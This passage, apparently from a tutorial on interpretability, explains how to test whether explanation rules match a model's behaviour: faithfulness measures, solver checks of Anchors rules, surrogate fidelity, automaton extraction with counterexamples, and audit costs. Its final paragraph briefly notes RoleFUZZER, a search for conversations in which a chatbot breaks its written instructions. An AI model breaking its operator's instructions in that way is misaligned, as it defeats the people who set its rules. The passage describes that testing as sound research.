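Anchors gives each prediction its own rule, so a collection of its explanations needs a different check from a single rule. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) proposes two measures. Consistency is the chance that the model gives the same output for two inputs that receive the same explanation. Sufficiency is the chance that it gives the same output for two inputs when the first one's explanation also applies to the second, even if the second received a different explanation.

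They illustrate this with a model that names the habitat in a photograph. If the explanation for "savannah" is that the picture contains a zebra, consistency is measured on the other pictures with that explanation. Sufficiency is measured on all pictures that contain a zebra, including one with the explanation "contains a baobab tree".

Consistency and sufficiency can differ widely. Suppose 50 of the shop's messages mention something broken. The explanation for 20 of them is "mentions something broken", and the model marks all 20. The explanation for the other 30 is "thanks the shop", and the model marks only six. For each message in the group of 20, consistency is 100%, but sufficiency is (20 + 6) / 50 = 52%. A reader who took "mentions something broken" as a general rule would be wrong about almost half the messages it applies to.

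For Anchors, sufficiency equals precision when precision is measured on the inputs that actually occur. Averaging sufficiency over all inputs gives a score for the whole collection of explanations. Consistency is the success rate of a simulator that receives only the explanation, not the input, and guesses each output in proportion to how often that output occurs with the explanation.

Overly specific explanations score well on both measures. If the explanation of each message were its full text, consistency and sufficiency would both be perfect. Dasgupta and colleagues show that nobody can verify the faithfulness of an unknown explanation system by sampling unless many inputs share the same explanation. They also stress that both scores depend on where the inputs come from. If an explanation of an animal recogniser ignores marsupials, it might be good enough in North America but not in Australia.

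### Checking every possible input

With some models, a computer can check a rule against every possible input rather than a sample. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, did this for boosted trees, which add up scores from many small decision trees and predict the class with the highest total. They translated each tree into logical constraints and used a solver to look for an input that satisfies the rule but gets a different prediction from the one the rule gives. The solver either finds a counterexample or proves there is none.

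Their small demonstration model sorts animals into seven classes. It classifies a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchors gives the rule "if an animal has no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins, the prediction is reptile". A toad in the same dataset meets all four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. This is because the model gives animals without a tail a higher amphibian score and venomous animals a higher reptile score, and the toad has neither a tail nor venom. The rule omits both features but includes hair and teeth, which the model doesn't use.

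The main experiment used larger models, with 50 trees per class, on five datasets. The researchers obtained an Anchors rule for every distinct row and checked each rule over the whole feature space, meaning every possible combination of feature values:

| Dataset | Features | Average conditions per rule | Rules with at least one exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 12 | 2.8 | 80.5% |
| Loans | 9 | 1.3 | 3.0% |
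| Reoffending, North Carolina | 15 | 3.3 | 99.4% |
| Reoffending, COMPAS | 11 | 2.2 | 84.4% |
| German credit | 21 | 2.2 | 99.7% |

These percentages count the rules that have at least one exception, and don't show how often those rules fail. Anchors accepts rules with up to 5% exceptions, so a rule could meet that standard and still fail the exact check. The German credit rules leave about 19 features free on average. Even if each feature had only two values, there would be 2¹⁹ = 524,288 combinations, and a single exception among them is enough to fail. The experiment does show that these rules are not guarantees. On the German data, even the shortest rules without exceptions needed 6.3 conditions on average, compared with 2.2 for Anchors.

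Another objection is that many of the combinations never occur. In the income data, for example, the solver can consider an unmarried husband. Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, acknowledges this possible criticism of the 2019 results, which he co-authored. An exception that no real person could match matters little to someone predicting the model's behaviour on real applicants.

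In *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) try to exclude such inputs automatically. Their method searches the training data for relationships between features that hold without exception, such as "if the relationship is husband, the person is married". The solver then considers only inputs that satisfy these relationships. This can only remove counterexamples, so every rule that passed before still passes, and some that failed now pass. Yu and colleagues report that the estimated correctness of Anchors may improve significantly. The method can also shorten the rules that the solver itself produces, since a rule that includes "husband" no longer needs "married".

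The result depends on whether those relationships hold outside the training data. From six example rows, the method learns that every married woman has the relationship "wife". It would therefore exclude a married woman whom the survey recorded as another relative of the householder, along with any counterexample she represents. A larger dataset makes such mistakes less likely, but a combination can still be missing because it is rare. Any reasonable exclusion would also keep some counterexamples, such as the toad, which was a row in the original dataset.

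Marques-Silva describes the later results as less negative on average, but still doubts that methods like Anchors can justify trust in a model. He cites separate work that estimated how often such explanations go with the wrong prediction and found the likelihood significant. That frequency is closer to what most users need to know than whether any exception exists. For single decision trees, *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) presents rules that may have exceptions but have a guaranteed level of precision, and most of them are short. On the same trees, Anchors with its usual threshold of 0.95 did not produce rules that were both precise and short, whether it sampled from the data or uniformly from all combinations.

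Exact checking is practical for decision trees and boosted trees, but according to Marques-Silva it was still difficult to scale to neural networks in 2023. If the shop's model were a neural network that reads free text, the shop would face a further problem because nobody can write down which strings of words a customer might send, whereas one line of logic is enough to exclude an unmarried husband.

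## Why high agreement on familiar inputs can hide divergence

A rule can agree closely with the model on a sample of messages and poorly on other inputs, even if the sample is large enough to make sampling error negligible. The sample may contain very few of the kinds of input on which the rule and the model differ. Two features may occur together so often that the sample can't show which one the model uses. If the rule comes from a simplified version of the model, the simplification may have dropped something that matters only for unfamiliar inputs. Many different rules also fit any finite sample.

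### Rare inputs barely affect an average

Suppose the shop finds a better rule: the model marks a message if and only if the customer is unhappy with an order or customer service. This rule agrees with the model on 98.5% of 1,000 new messages. Ten of those messages are sarcastic complaints, such as "Wonderful, a third broken kettle." The rule predicts "complaint" for all ten, but the model marks only one.

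| Kind of message | Number | Rule and model agree | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 990 | 984 | 99.4% |
| Sarcastic | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| All | 1,000 | 985 | 98.5% |

Overall agreement is an average in which each kind of message counts in proportion to how common it is:

agreement = (share ordinary × 99.4%) + (share sarcastic × 10%)

Sarcastic messages make up 1% of the shop's mail, so, like the Portuguese messages earlier, they hardly affect overall agreement. Suppose the shop also runs the model on replies to its social media posts, and half of those are sarcastic. Agreement on the replies is 0.5 × 99.4% + 0.5 × 10%, or about 55%, even though the agreement rate for each kind of message is the same as before.

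The new feed can reverse the ranking of two rules. If the model again marks 100 of the 1,000 messages, and these are 99 of the 990 ordinary ones and one of the ten sarcastic ones, it marks 10% of each kind. The rule "the model never marks a message" then agrees with the model 90% of the time on both feeds, which is clearly worse than the new rule on the shop's mail but far better on the social media replies.

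Kappa and IoU would not have revealed the problem to the shop, because both are calculated from the same mail, with the same ten sarcastic messages in it. If the six disagreements on ordinary messages split evenly between the two kinds of error, the new rule has a kappa of about 0.92 and an IoU of about 0.87, compared with 0.63 and 0.50 for the original rule about orders.

Scoring each kind of message separately would reveal the problem if someone thought to make sarcasm a category. Ten messages are also too few for a precise estimate. An exact 95% confidence interval for one match in ten runs from about 0.3% to 45%, so agreement on the half-sarcastic feed could be between about 50% and 72%.

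Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found that fidelity can collapse in one region of a real dataset. He trained a neural network to predict house prices in California, then fitted a linear formula (a weighted sum of the inputs) to the network's predictions. Training used only the middle 80% of homes by income. He measured fidelity as

R² = 1 − (mean squared difference between formula and network) / (variance of the network's predictions)

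so that 1 means a perfect match and 0 means that the formula does no better than always guessing the network's average prediction. Fidelity was about 0.65 for homes in the middle of the income range, but only 0.289 for the tenth with the lowest incomes. For the tenth with the highest incomes it was again about 0.65, although training had excluded those homes too. Unfamiliar inputs therefore don't always reduce fidelity, and a score from the middle of the range gives no indication of which end will be a problem.

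The example has two weaknesses. A fidelity of 0.65 is only moderate, so the example doesn't show a near-perfect match failing. And because R² divides by the variance of the network's predictions, it can fall when those predictions vary less among poorer homes, even if the formula's errors stay the same size. Eshbaugh attributes the drop to the network behaving less linearly for those homes.

### Features that occur together

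Someone reading the counterexamples could notice the sarcastic messages, because they are in the sample. But when two features always occur together, there may be no counterexamples to read. Suppose the shop's model responds to negative words, such as "broken" and "useless". If every unhappy customer used such words and nobody else did, the rule about unhappy customers would match the model on every message, and nobody could tell from the messages, however many they read, that the rule names the wrong feature.

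Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, use a small example to prove that a rule can have perfect fidelity on the data while naming a feature that the model ignores. Each input consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, which are always equal in the data. The model outputs 1 when x₂ ≥ 0, and the rule predicts 1 when x₁ ≥ 0. The two agree on every input in the data but would disagree on an input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1.

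The features don't have to match perfectly. Write L(a, b) for the share of inputs on which a and b disagree. Then

L(a, c) ≤ L(a, b) + L(b, c)

because a and c can differ on an input only if a differs from b there or b differs from c. Suppose a model uses race, and a second classifier without access to race disagrees with it on 1% of people. If a readable rule that doesn't mention race disagrees with the second classifier on 2%, it disagrees with the original model on at most 3%. So a rule can leave out a feature that the model uses and still have high fidelity, as long as the other features contain enough information to make up for it.

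Lakkaraju and Bastani tested how such rules affect people's judgement. They used records of about 32,000 defendants whom US courts had released on bail, with 37 features for each. They first asked 47 law students which features a model should and shouldn't use to predict whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to use earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two features the students most wanted. The model was itself a readable list of rules, so they could show some students how it really worked.

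They also produced three rule-based descriptions of the model and measured their fidelity on held-out defendants. In the main study, each of 41 students saw either the model's own rules or one of the descriptions, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it:

| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail and court history | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
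| The model's own rules | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| A description | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| A description | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| A description | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

All four groups judged the same model, but their trust in it depended mainly on whether the descriptions they read mentioned race and gender. The reasons they gave confirm this. The researchers had warned them that the descriptions showed correlations rather than causes, but this evidently didn't prevent the mistake. With only about ten students per group, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between roughly 10% and 70% or more is unlikely to be due to chance.

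The researchers designed these descriptions to mislead, but someone could write a similar one without meaning to. The description with the highest fidelity mentioned race and gender, but it scored only 0.7 percentage points higher than the best one that omitted them. A slight preference for shorter rules, or for rules that sound reasonable, could outweigh that difference. The fidelity scores also can't show why leaving out race and gender lowers fidelity so little. Other features may act as proxies for them, or race and gender may change the model's output for so few defendants that the average hides the difference, as it does with the sarcastic messages.

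Another six students were able to explore the model interactively, for example by asking how it treats defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted it. The group was tiny, but the result suggests that people can avoid the mistake if they can ask about a particular feature instead of relying on one summary.

Language models can also agree on answers while depending on different words. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) compared eleven language models with each other rather than with stated rules, but their method separates agreement on outputs from agreement on what the outputs depend on. In one test, they used BoolQ, a collection of yes/no questions about short passages. For each question, they recorded a model's log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. They then deleted single words and recorded how much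 the log-odds changed.

Across pairs of models, the median squared correlation was 0.719 between the two sets of log-odds and 0.168 between the two sets of changes. So one model's answers predicted another's fairly well, but the words that mattered to one model were a poor guide to the words that mattered to the other.

Part of this gap arises because both models usually answer correctly. When whole sentences were deleted instead of words, the medians were 0.718 for the log-odds and 0.451 for the changes. Among questions whose correct answer was yes, most of the gap disappeared, with medians of 0.498 and 0.428. Among the yes questions that both models got right, the order reversed, with 0.214 for the log-odds and 0.559 for the changes. This last comparison is hard to interpret, because keeping only questions on which both models lean the same way changes the spread of the log-odds. As with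 the two models for tables described earlier, agreement between systems that are both usually right is a poor guide to whether they depend on the same evidence. The same applies to a rule and a model if the rule is a sensible definition of a complaint and the model is good at recognising complaints.

The averages also hide large differences between questions. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to guess which sentence of a passage most influenced GPT-4o. The guess was right 82% of the time in the third of cases where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, but only 47% of the time in the rest.

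### Simplifications fitted to familiar data

Researchers often simplify a network before they try to describe it, for instance by keeping only the largest patterns in its internal numbers. A simplified version that reproduces the network's outputs on familiar inputs may still work differently. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether simplified versions also match the original network on less familiar inputs.

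The researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on 200,000 strings of nested brackets. The strings used 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The network had to predict a closing bracket at least ten positions after the bracket it closes, which requires finding the most recent bracket that is still open and recalling its type.

The network appears to do this in two steps. Its first layer computes how deeply nested each position is. In the second layer, each position has a query and a key, each a list of 32 numbers. The network compares the current position's query with the keys at that position and earlier ones, and gives more weight, or attention, to the positions whose keys match best. Most of the attention usually goes to the open bracket at the right depth.

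The researchers simplified this second layer in three ways:

- They kept only the few directions in which the keys and queries varied most, using a technique called singular value decomposition.
- They sorted the keys and queries into clusters and replaced each one with the centre of its cluster.
- They gave all the attention to the position with the best match and none to the others ("one-hot attention").

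The directions and clusters came from 1,000 training strings. One-hot attention didn't depend on any data. For each simplification, the researchers counted how often the simplified network and the original made the same prediction on four test sets of 20,000 strings:

| Test set | What is new about it | Original network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Seen structures | The particular brackets, but not the pattern of opening and closing | Perfect |
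| Unseen structures, short | The pattern of opening and closing | Nearly perfect |
| Unseen structures, long | The pattern, in strings of more than 32 symbols | Nearly perfect |
| Unseen depths | Nesting beyond the training limit, up to 20 deep | About 75% |

The structure of a string ignores bracket types, so "([])[]" and "[()]()" have the same structure: open, open, close, close, open, close.

The simplified network used only four of the 32 directions and matched the original almost 100% of the time on seen structures. It matched considerably less often on unseen structures, although the original still got nearly everything right. Clustering produced a similar gap. Someone who studied only the simplified version would have wrongly expected the original to fail on unseen structures.

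When the simplified networks made mistakes on unseen structures, they tended to attend to a position an even number of places away from the right one. This suggests that simplification kept the distinction between odd and even depths, which is prominent in the keys and queries and was enough for the familiar strings, but lost some of the finer differences between depths.

One-hot attention erred in the opposite direction. It matched the original network well on every test set except the one with unseen depths, where it was slightly more accurate than the original. On these deeper strings, the original often gives the most attention to the right bracket but also gives some to others, which can make its prediction wrong. One-hot attention removes that interference. A person might summarise the simplified network as "it finds the last open bracket and closes it". This rule is correct for brackets,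 but anyone using it to predict the original network's behaviour would overestimate its accuracy on deeply nested strings. The result also shows that a simplification can fail to match the original on new inputs even if it was not fitted to the old ones.

The test with seen structures was easier than an ordinary held-out test. A string of 15 bracket pairs can have any of 9,694,845 structures, so a fresh string from the training source almost always has one the model hasn't seen. The strings with seen structures were mostly short, and none was longer than 30 symbols. Friedman and colleagues also tested fresh strings from the training source and got nearly the same results as for long strings with unseen structures. An ordinary random sample would therefore have revealed the gap on new structures. Only the strings with deeper nesting were clearly out-of-distribution.

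The researchers found a similar gap in larger transformers that predict the next character of computer code. They trained these on Java functions and simplified their attention heads, the units that each compute their own attention pattern, one at a time. The simplified and original networks agreed more often on new Java functions than on functions in JavaScript, PHP or Go. The gap was largest for words that had already appeared in the same function. For one head, agreement on these words was 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. That head seems to help the network copy earlier text. The gap was smaller for predictions of spaces and Java's reserved words, which depend more on nearby text.

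New inputs did not always produce a gap. None was visible on Java functions with deeper nesting than the training examples, perhaps because the surrounding code usually shows which bracket comes next. In another task, translating instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands, there was no visible gap when a familiar verb appeared in new combinations, and only a small one when the sequences were longer. All these networks were small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. They suggest that simplifying several together might have larger effects, but did not test this.

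Friedman and colleagues offer two explanations for the gaps. The data used to fit the simplification may lack the relevant inputs, in which case adding some, such as more deeply nested strings, might help. Or the data may include a feature that matters but accounts for little of the variation in the network's internal numbers. A method that keeps only the largest patterns would then drop that feature, and more data of the same kind would not fix the problem.

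A rule can also match a model closely and still miss most of what makes the model useful. In another experiment, Eshbaugh fitted a linear formula to a network that predicts medical insurance costs, and the formula's fidelity was 0.92. Measured against the actual costs, the network had an R² of 0.87 and the formula 0.67. A linear formula fitted directly to the costs reached 0.78, so the formula that imitated the network had lost the network's whole advantage over a much simpler method.

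### Many rules fit the same record

Even a rule that matches the model on every tested input has rivals that match it equally well. The philosopher Saul Kripke gave a famous example in 1982, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. We would naturally say that by "plus" they mean addition. But their answers fit another operation, "quus", equally well:

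x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

When asked for 68 + 57, a person should answer 125 if they mean addition and 5 if they mean quus. Their past answers fit both meanings equally well.

Kripke's imaginary sceptic claims that even if we knew everything about a person's past behaviour and mind, no fact would make it true that they meant addition. Philosophers disagree about whether that is right, but testing a rule against a model relies only on the weaker point that a finite record of outputs is compatible with more than one rule.

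When a model has few possible inputs, one can count the rules that fit its test results. Craven's toy network, for example, has only 32 possible inputs. If someone has tested 24 of them, the output for each of the other eight could still be on or off, so 2⁸ = 256 complete rules fit the results. Each further test halves that number, and only one rule is left after all 32 inputs have been tested. A model with 20 yes/no features has 1,048,576 possible inputs, so even if a stated rule matches the model on all 1,000 inputs tested, 2 to the power of 1,047,576 rules still fit the results.

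Most of these rules are as contrived as quus, but some are plausible. Suppose none of the messages the shop has tested is longer than 300 words. The rule "the model marks a message if the customer is unhappy" then fits the record as well as "the model marks a message if the customer is unhappy and says so in the first 300 words". The longer rule would be correct if the model cut messages off after 300 words. Most people would choose the shorter rule because it is simpler, but the test results don't support that choice.

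The shop can run its model again, unlike someone trying to work out what another person meant in the past. It can write a message with 400 words of praise followed by a complaint and see whether the model marks it. If it does, the shop can reject the rule about the first 300 words, though not a similar rule about the first 500. Testing more messages of the usual length would never have distinguished between the two original rules.

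## Searching for inputs on which rule and model disagree

One way to search for a counterexample is to write a 400-word message and test whether the model processes all of it. Waiting for a counterexample to arrive among ordinary messages can take a long time. If the rule and the model disagree on one message in 100,000, the shop needs about 300,000 random messages for a 95% chance of seeing at least one disagreement, by the same calculation used earlier for the Portuguese messages.

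A search can produce a rare kind of message directly, so the number of attempts it needs depends on how often rule and model disagree on such messages, not on how often customers send them. Suppose they disagree on half of all sarcastic complaints in Portuguese. The hard part is thinking to try such complaints, but someone who does should find a disagreement in about two attempts.

A search needs a rule that a program can run, query access to the model (the ability to run it on any chosen input) and a way to propose inputs. The search runs both the rule and the model on every proposed input, so bad proposals waste queries but can't create false counterexamples. With a plain-language rule, the simulator may still create one by misreading a message, so someone should reread each counterexample before counting it.

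If there are few possible inputs, one can try them all, though this is impossible for customer messages. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) did this with language models by turning tables with a few discrete features into sentences, covering every combination of values. The model's predictions for all of them give its complete decision boundary on those inputs.

When there are too many inputs to test them all, it helps to choose ones on which the remaining candidate rules disagree. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, describe a general strategy for auditing a hidden model. The auditor keeps a list of all candidate models that fit the answers so far, then picks the input guaranteed to eliminate the most candidates, whatever the answer. If each query halves the list, ten queries reduce 1,024 candidates to one. Randomly chosen inputs eliminate far fewer candidates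 when the candidates agree on nearly all inputs.

### Extracting an automaton with queries

In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) made the search for disagreements part of extracting the rule. Their recurrent networks read a string one symbol at a time, update a list of numbers called the network's state after each symbol, and accept or reject the string at the end. The rule is a finite automaton, a diagram with a fixed number of states and an arrow from each state for every possible symbol. The automaton accepts a string if following the arrow for each symbol in turn ends at an accepting state.

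The method uses L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns an automaton by asking two kinds of question. A membership query asks whether the network accepts a particular string, and the program answers it by running the network. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton matches the network on every string, and requires a counterexample if it doesn't. Since there are infinitely many strings, Weiss and colleagues only approximate the answer to the equivalence query. They do so by comparing the proposed automaton with a second simplified description of the network, which they call an abstraction:

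1. L* makes membership queries and proposes the smallest automaton that fits the answers.
2. The program sorts the network's states into groups, starting with a single group. Treating each group as one state gives the abstraction.
3. The program follows the automaton and the abstraction in parallel, one symbol at a time.
4. If the network and the automaton classify a string differently along the way, the program returns that string as a counterexample.
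5. If two strings lead to the same group but to different states of the automaton, the program looks for an ending that exposes the conflict. The automaton has no redundant states, so some ending makes it accept one of the two strings and reject the other. The abstraction has to treat both alike.
6. The program adds the ending to both strings and runs them through the network. If the automaton is wrong about either, L* receives that string and builds a new automaton. If the automaton is right about both, the abstraction was too coarse, so the program splits the group and starts the comparison again.
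7. The process ends when no conflicts remain or time runs out.

For example, suppose a network accepts strings of balanced brackets, and L* has proposed an automaton that can handle only one level of nesting. It accepts "()" and "()()", but it rejects any string that opens a second bracket before closing the first. The comparison might then run into these two conflicts:

| Strings in the same group | Ending | Automaton | Network | Result |
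|---|---|---|---|---|
| "(" and "((" | ")" | Accepts "()", rejects "(()" | Accepts "()", rejects "(()" | The program splits the group |
| "(" and "(()" | ")" | Accepts "()", rejects "(())" | Accepts both | "(())" is a counterexample |

Grouping "(" with "((" was a mistake, because "(" has one unclosed bracket and "((" has two. "(()" also has one, so grouping it with "(" was sensible, and that grouping exposed the automaton's error. L* now builds an automaton that handles two levels of nesting, and "((()))" will be a counterexample to it.

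The method checks every conflict against the network, so it never returns a false counterexample. But it can stop too early if the automaton and the abstraction are wrong in the same way. Weiss and colleagues reduce this risk by giving the program one accepted and one rejected string at the start, and by making the first split much finer than the later ones. Even so, in one of 54 runs on randomly generated languages, the program accepted a two-state automaton for a network trained on a language that needs five states. In 36 of the runs, the final automaton matched the training language exactly.

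### Comparison with random sampling

To compare their search with random sampling, Weiss and colleagues trained two networks of different designs, a GRU and an LSTM, on balanced brackets with the letters a to z scattered among them. The training sets contained about 44,700 strings with up to 11 levels of nesting, and both networks classified all of them correctly. L* then had 400 seconds to extract an automaton from each network, with counterexamples coming either from the search or from a sampler that tried up to 1,000 random strings of each length:

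| Network | Source of counterexamples | Counterexamples | Levels of nesting handled | Agreement with network on training strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | Search | 10 | 8 | 99.98% |
| GRU | Random sampling | 2 | 2 | 87.12% |
| LSTM | Search | 9 | 8 | 99.98% |
| LSTM | Random sampling | 3 | 3 | 94.19% |

The search found each counterexample in about 1 to 14 seconds. On the LSTM, the random sampler needed 231.5 seconds to find its last counterexample, a string of 24 symbols. The alphabet has 28 symbols, so a random string of six symbols is "((()))" only about once in 480 million tries (28⁶). Longer strings with letters among the brackets offer more chances, but deep nesting remains very rare.

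The low agreement of the sampled automata is visible only because more than half of the training strings were balanced by design. Random strings rarely contain nested brackets, so an automaton that handles two levels of nesting would agree with the network on almost all of them. A poor rule extracted by random sampling would therefore also have scored well if tested on random strings.

### Counterexamples to the rule and errors by the model

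The second-to-last counterexample for the GRU was an unbalanced string that the network wrongly accepted, even though the network made no mistakes on its training set. The random sampler found no such string.

Weiss and colleagues say that this happened often with networks that had perfect scores on large training and test sets. They give details for three networks. Each had classified every string correctly in a training set of 20,000 or 40,000 and a test set of 2,000. The counts below leave out the strings that the researchers supplied at the start:

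| The network learned to recognise | Counterexamples found | Network wrong | Network right | States in last automaton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple email addresses | 7 | 3 | 4 | 134 |
| The digits 1 to 5 in order, with letters anywhere | 14 | 5 | 9 | 118 |
| Simple lists in square brackets | 13 | 8 | 5 | 441 |

The email network accepted "5x.nem", which has no @ sign. The search found this string in a few seconds, while random sampling found no counterexamples to the automaton in 400 seconds.

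All 34 strings are counterexamples to whichever automaton L* had proposed at the time, but the network was wrong about only 16 of them. With only two possible outputs, exactly one of the rule and the model is right about each counterexample. The shop's model is wrong to ignore "Wonderful, a third broken kettle", but it is right to ignore the cheerful note about the glued mug, where the rule about orders is wrong. Some model errors are not counterexamples, because a faithful rule reproduces them, as the rule about exclamation marks does.

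For the digits network, L* first proposed a rule that was correct for the task but unfaithful to the network. The rule, proposed after 9.5 seconds, was an automaton that perfectly defined the strings the network was supposed to accept. A person checking it against common sense would have stopped there. The program searched for another 85 seconds and found that the network accepts "aca11", which contains only one of the five digits. To describe the network, L* had to make the automaton larger and less sensible.

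### Where automaton extraction breaks down

The last automaton for the digits network agreed with the network on all its training strings and on more than 99.9% of random strings at every length tested. The one for the email network did little better than chance on the training strings. Weiss and colleagues suspect that this network had learned something too complicated for a small automaton to describe. L* doesn't tolerate noise, and with such networks it becomes very slow and builds large automata, sometimes with more than 30,000 states.

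The method also needs access to the network's internal states, and it suits small alphabets because L* tests every symbol from every state. This is manageable with 28 symbols but not with the tens of thousands of words in customer messages.

Searching only for violations of one particular claim can save effort. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) checks whether every string that a network accepts also satisfies a given specification, which is the "only if" reading of a rule. It learns an automaton step by step, comparing it with the specification and using random samples to check it against the network. In its experiments, this found misclassified inputs faster than either random sampling alone or extracting a complete automaton first. The search also often found whole families of counterexamples, which are more useful than a single string for seeing what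 is wrong with a rule. If the automaton contains a loop on the way to a violation, repeating the loop any number of times gives another candidate counterexample.

### Proving that there are no counterexamples

If a search finds no input on which the rule and model disagree, one may still exist. For boosted trees, as described earlier, a solver can determine whether one does. Wurm proves that ruling one out is co-NP-complete for neural networks, both those built from ReLU units (which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise) and those that handle only yes/no values. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that can always prove quickly that none exists, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method is possible.

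The proof turns a logic puzzle, 3SAT, into a question about whether a rule holds. The puzzle is a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies them all. Wurm builds a ReLU network whose output reaches 1 only if the inputs encode a solution. The rule "if all inputs are between 0 and 1, the output is less than 1" then holds exactly when the puzzle has no solution. So a fast and reliable way of checking rules would also solve 3SAT quickly, which people have failed to do for decades.

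This result is about the worst case. A particular network and rule may be easy to check, and most real networks don't encode logic puzzles. But no single search method can be both fast and complete for every network, unless a widely held belief about computation is false.

Wurm also proves that the usual kinds of rules can't fully determine a ReLU network's numerical output unless that output is the same for every input. These rules are finite lists of "if" statements built from linear conditions on the inputs and outputs. If the output varies, there is always a small region of inputs where one can shift it slightly without breaking any of the rules, so a different network obeys the same list. The theorem matters less for a rule about labels. Once the shop applies a cut-off to a ReLU network's score, a finite list of linear conditions can in principle describe exactly which inputs the model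 marks, though the list may be far too long to read.

### How many queries an audit needs

What an auditor is allowed to ask makes an enormous difference to the cost. Yadav and colleagues consider an auditor who wants to know whether a hidden model ever responds to one particular feature. Testing random pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature takes on the order of

(1/ε) × ln(1/δ)

pairs, where ε is the share of pairs that would reveal the response and δ is the acceptable chance of missing it. With ε = 0.1% and δ = 5%, that is about 3,000 pairs.

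Yadav and colleagues show that one query is enough to tell whether a linear classifier uses a feature, if the model's owner returns the nearest input with the opposite label along with the prediction. The difference between the two inputs is proportional to the model's weights, so the model uses the feature if and only if the feature's value differs between them. Anchors-style rules may not help in the worst case, although typical ones considerably reduced the number of queries in the experiments. These results assume that the owner answers truthfully.

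Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, study an auditor with much less power, who cannot choose inputs. A company explains each decision with a region around the input and a simple rule that is supposed to match the model within that region. The auditor sees only a random sample of inputs with their decisions and explanations, and must estimate how many of the rules disagree with the model on more than an acceptable share of their regions.

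Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of inputs an audit needs is roughly proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the share of all inputs that fall into the smallest region. With far fewer inputs, any auditing method has at least a one-in-three chance of a badly wrong estimate for some model and some set of explanations. Checking the explanations from one half of the sample on the inputs in the other half works once the sample is sufficiently larger.

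Suppose the shop explains one decision with the rule "the model marks messages that mention both a cracked kettle and unanswered emails", and one message in 50,000 mentions both. To find 20 such messages, an auditor needs a random sample of about a million. A rule for the whole model doesn't have this problem because it covers every message, so λ is 1.

With many features, the regions can become very small. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct data on three nested spheres, where the model gives the middle sphere one label and the inner and outer spheres the other. A linear explanation within a ball around a point on the outer sphere either disagrees with the model on at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1 − d) of the data, where d is the number of dimensions. In 20 dimensions, that is less than one input in a billion. The example is artificial, but they argue that explanations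 of image classifiers are similarly narrow, since a map of the important pixels in one photograph rarely applies to another.

These bounds don't apply to an auditor who can query the model and could write 20 test messages about cracked kettles and unanswered emails in an afternoon. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg chose the restricted setting because they expect companies to disclose as little as possible, and they conclude that auditors need more access to the model. Even with query access, an auditor may not learn how often an explanation fails, because the failure rate depends on the messages customers send, and the 20 invented ones may not resemble them.

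### Using language models to propose counterexamples

There is usually no automaton to follow for a rule in ordinary language, but a language model can read the rule and write inputs that might break it. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* on rules about a model's internal features rather than its outputs. A sparse autoencoder breaks down a network's internal activity into thousands of features, each active on some texts and not on others. Researchers had found features that were more active on texts containing step-by-step reasoning and interpreted them as reasoning features.

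Ma and colleagues first inserted a few words or short phrases associated with each feature into ordinary web text. In each of the tested combinations of model, layer and dataset, this noticeably activated between 45% and 90% of the 100 most promising features. They then examined 248 features that had not responded. For each one, the language model Gemini 3 Pro guessed what pattern the feature might detect and wrote two kinds of test:

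- texts that contain the pattern but no reasoning, which count as counterexamples if the feature reaches more than half of its highest activation on the original reasoning texts
- paraphrases that keep the reasoning but avoid the pattern, which count if activation stays below 5% of that maximum

Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and could stop once it had three of each kind. None of the 248 features qualified as a reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or to a formal academic tone.

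The activations are measurements, but whether a text "contains reasoning" is a judgement, and Gemini both wrote the texts and gave the final verdict on each feature. The standard is also very strict, since a few counterexamples can be enough to reject a description that is right about most texts. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that these features track reasoning in general, but it doesn't measure how often the descriptions fail on ordinary texts.

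*RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) searches for conversations in which a chatbot breaks its written instructions, such as an instruction that a tutor must not give complete solutions. The instructions prescribe what the chatbot should do, but if we read them as a description of what it does, every breach is a counterexample.

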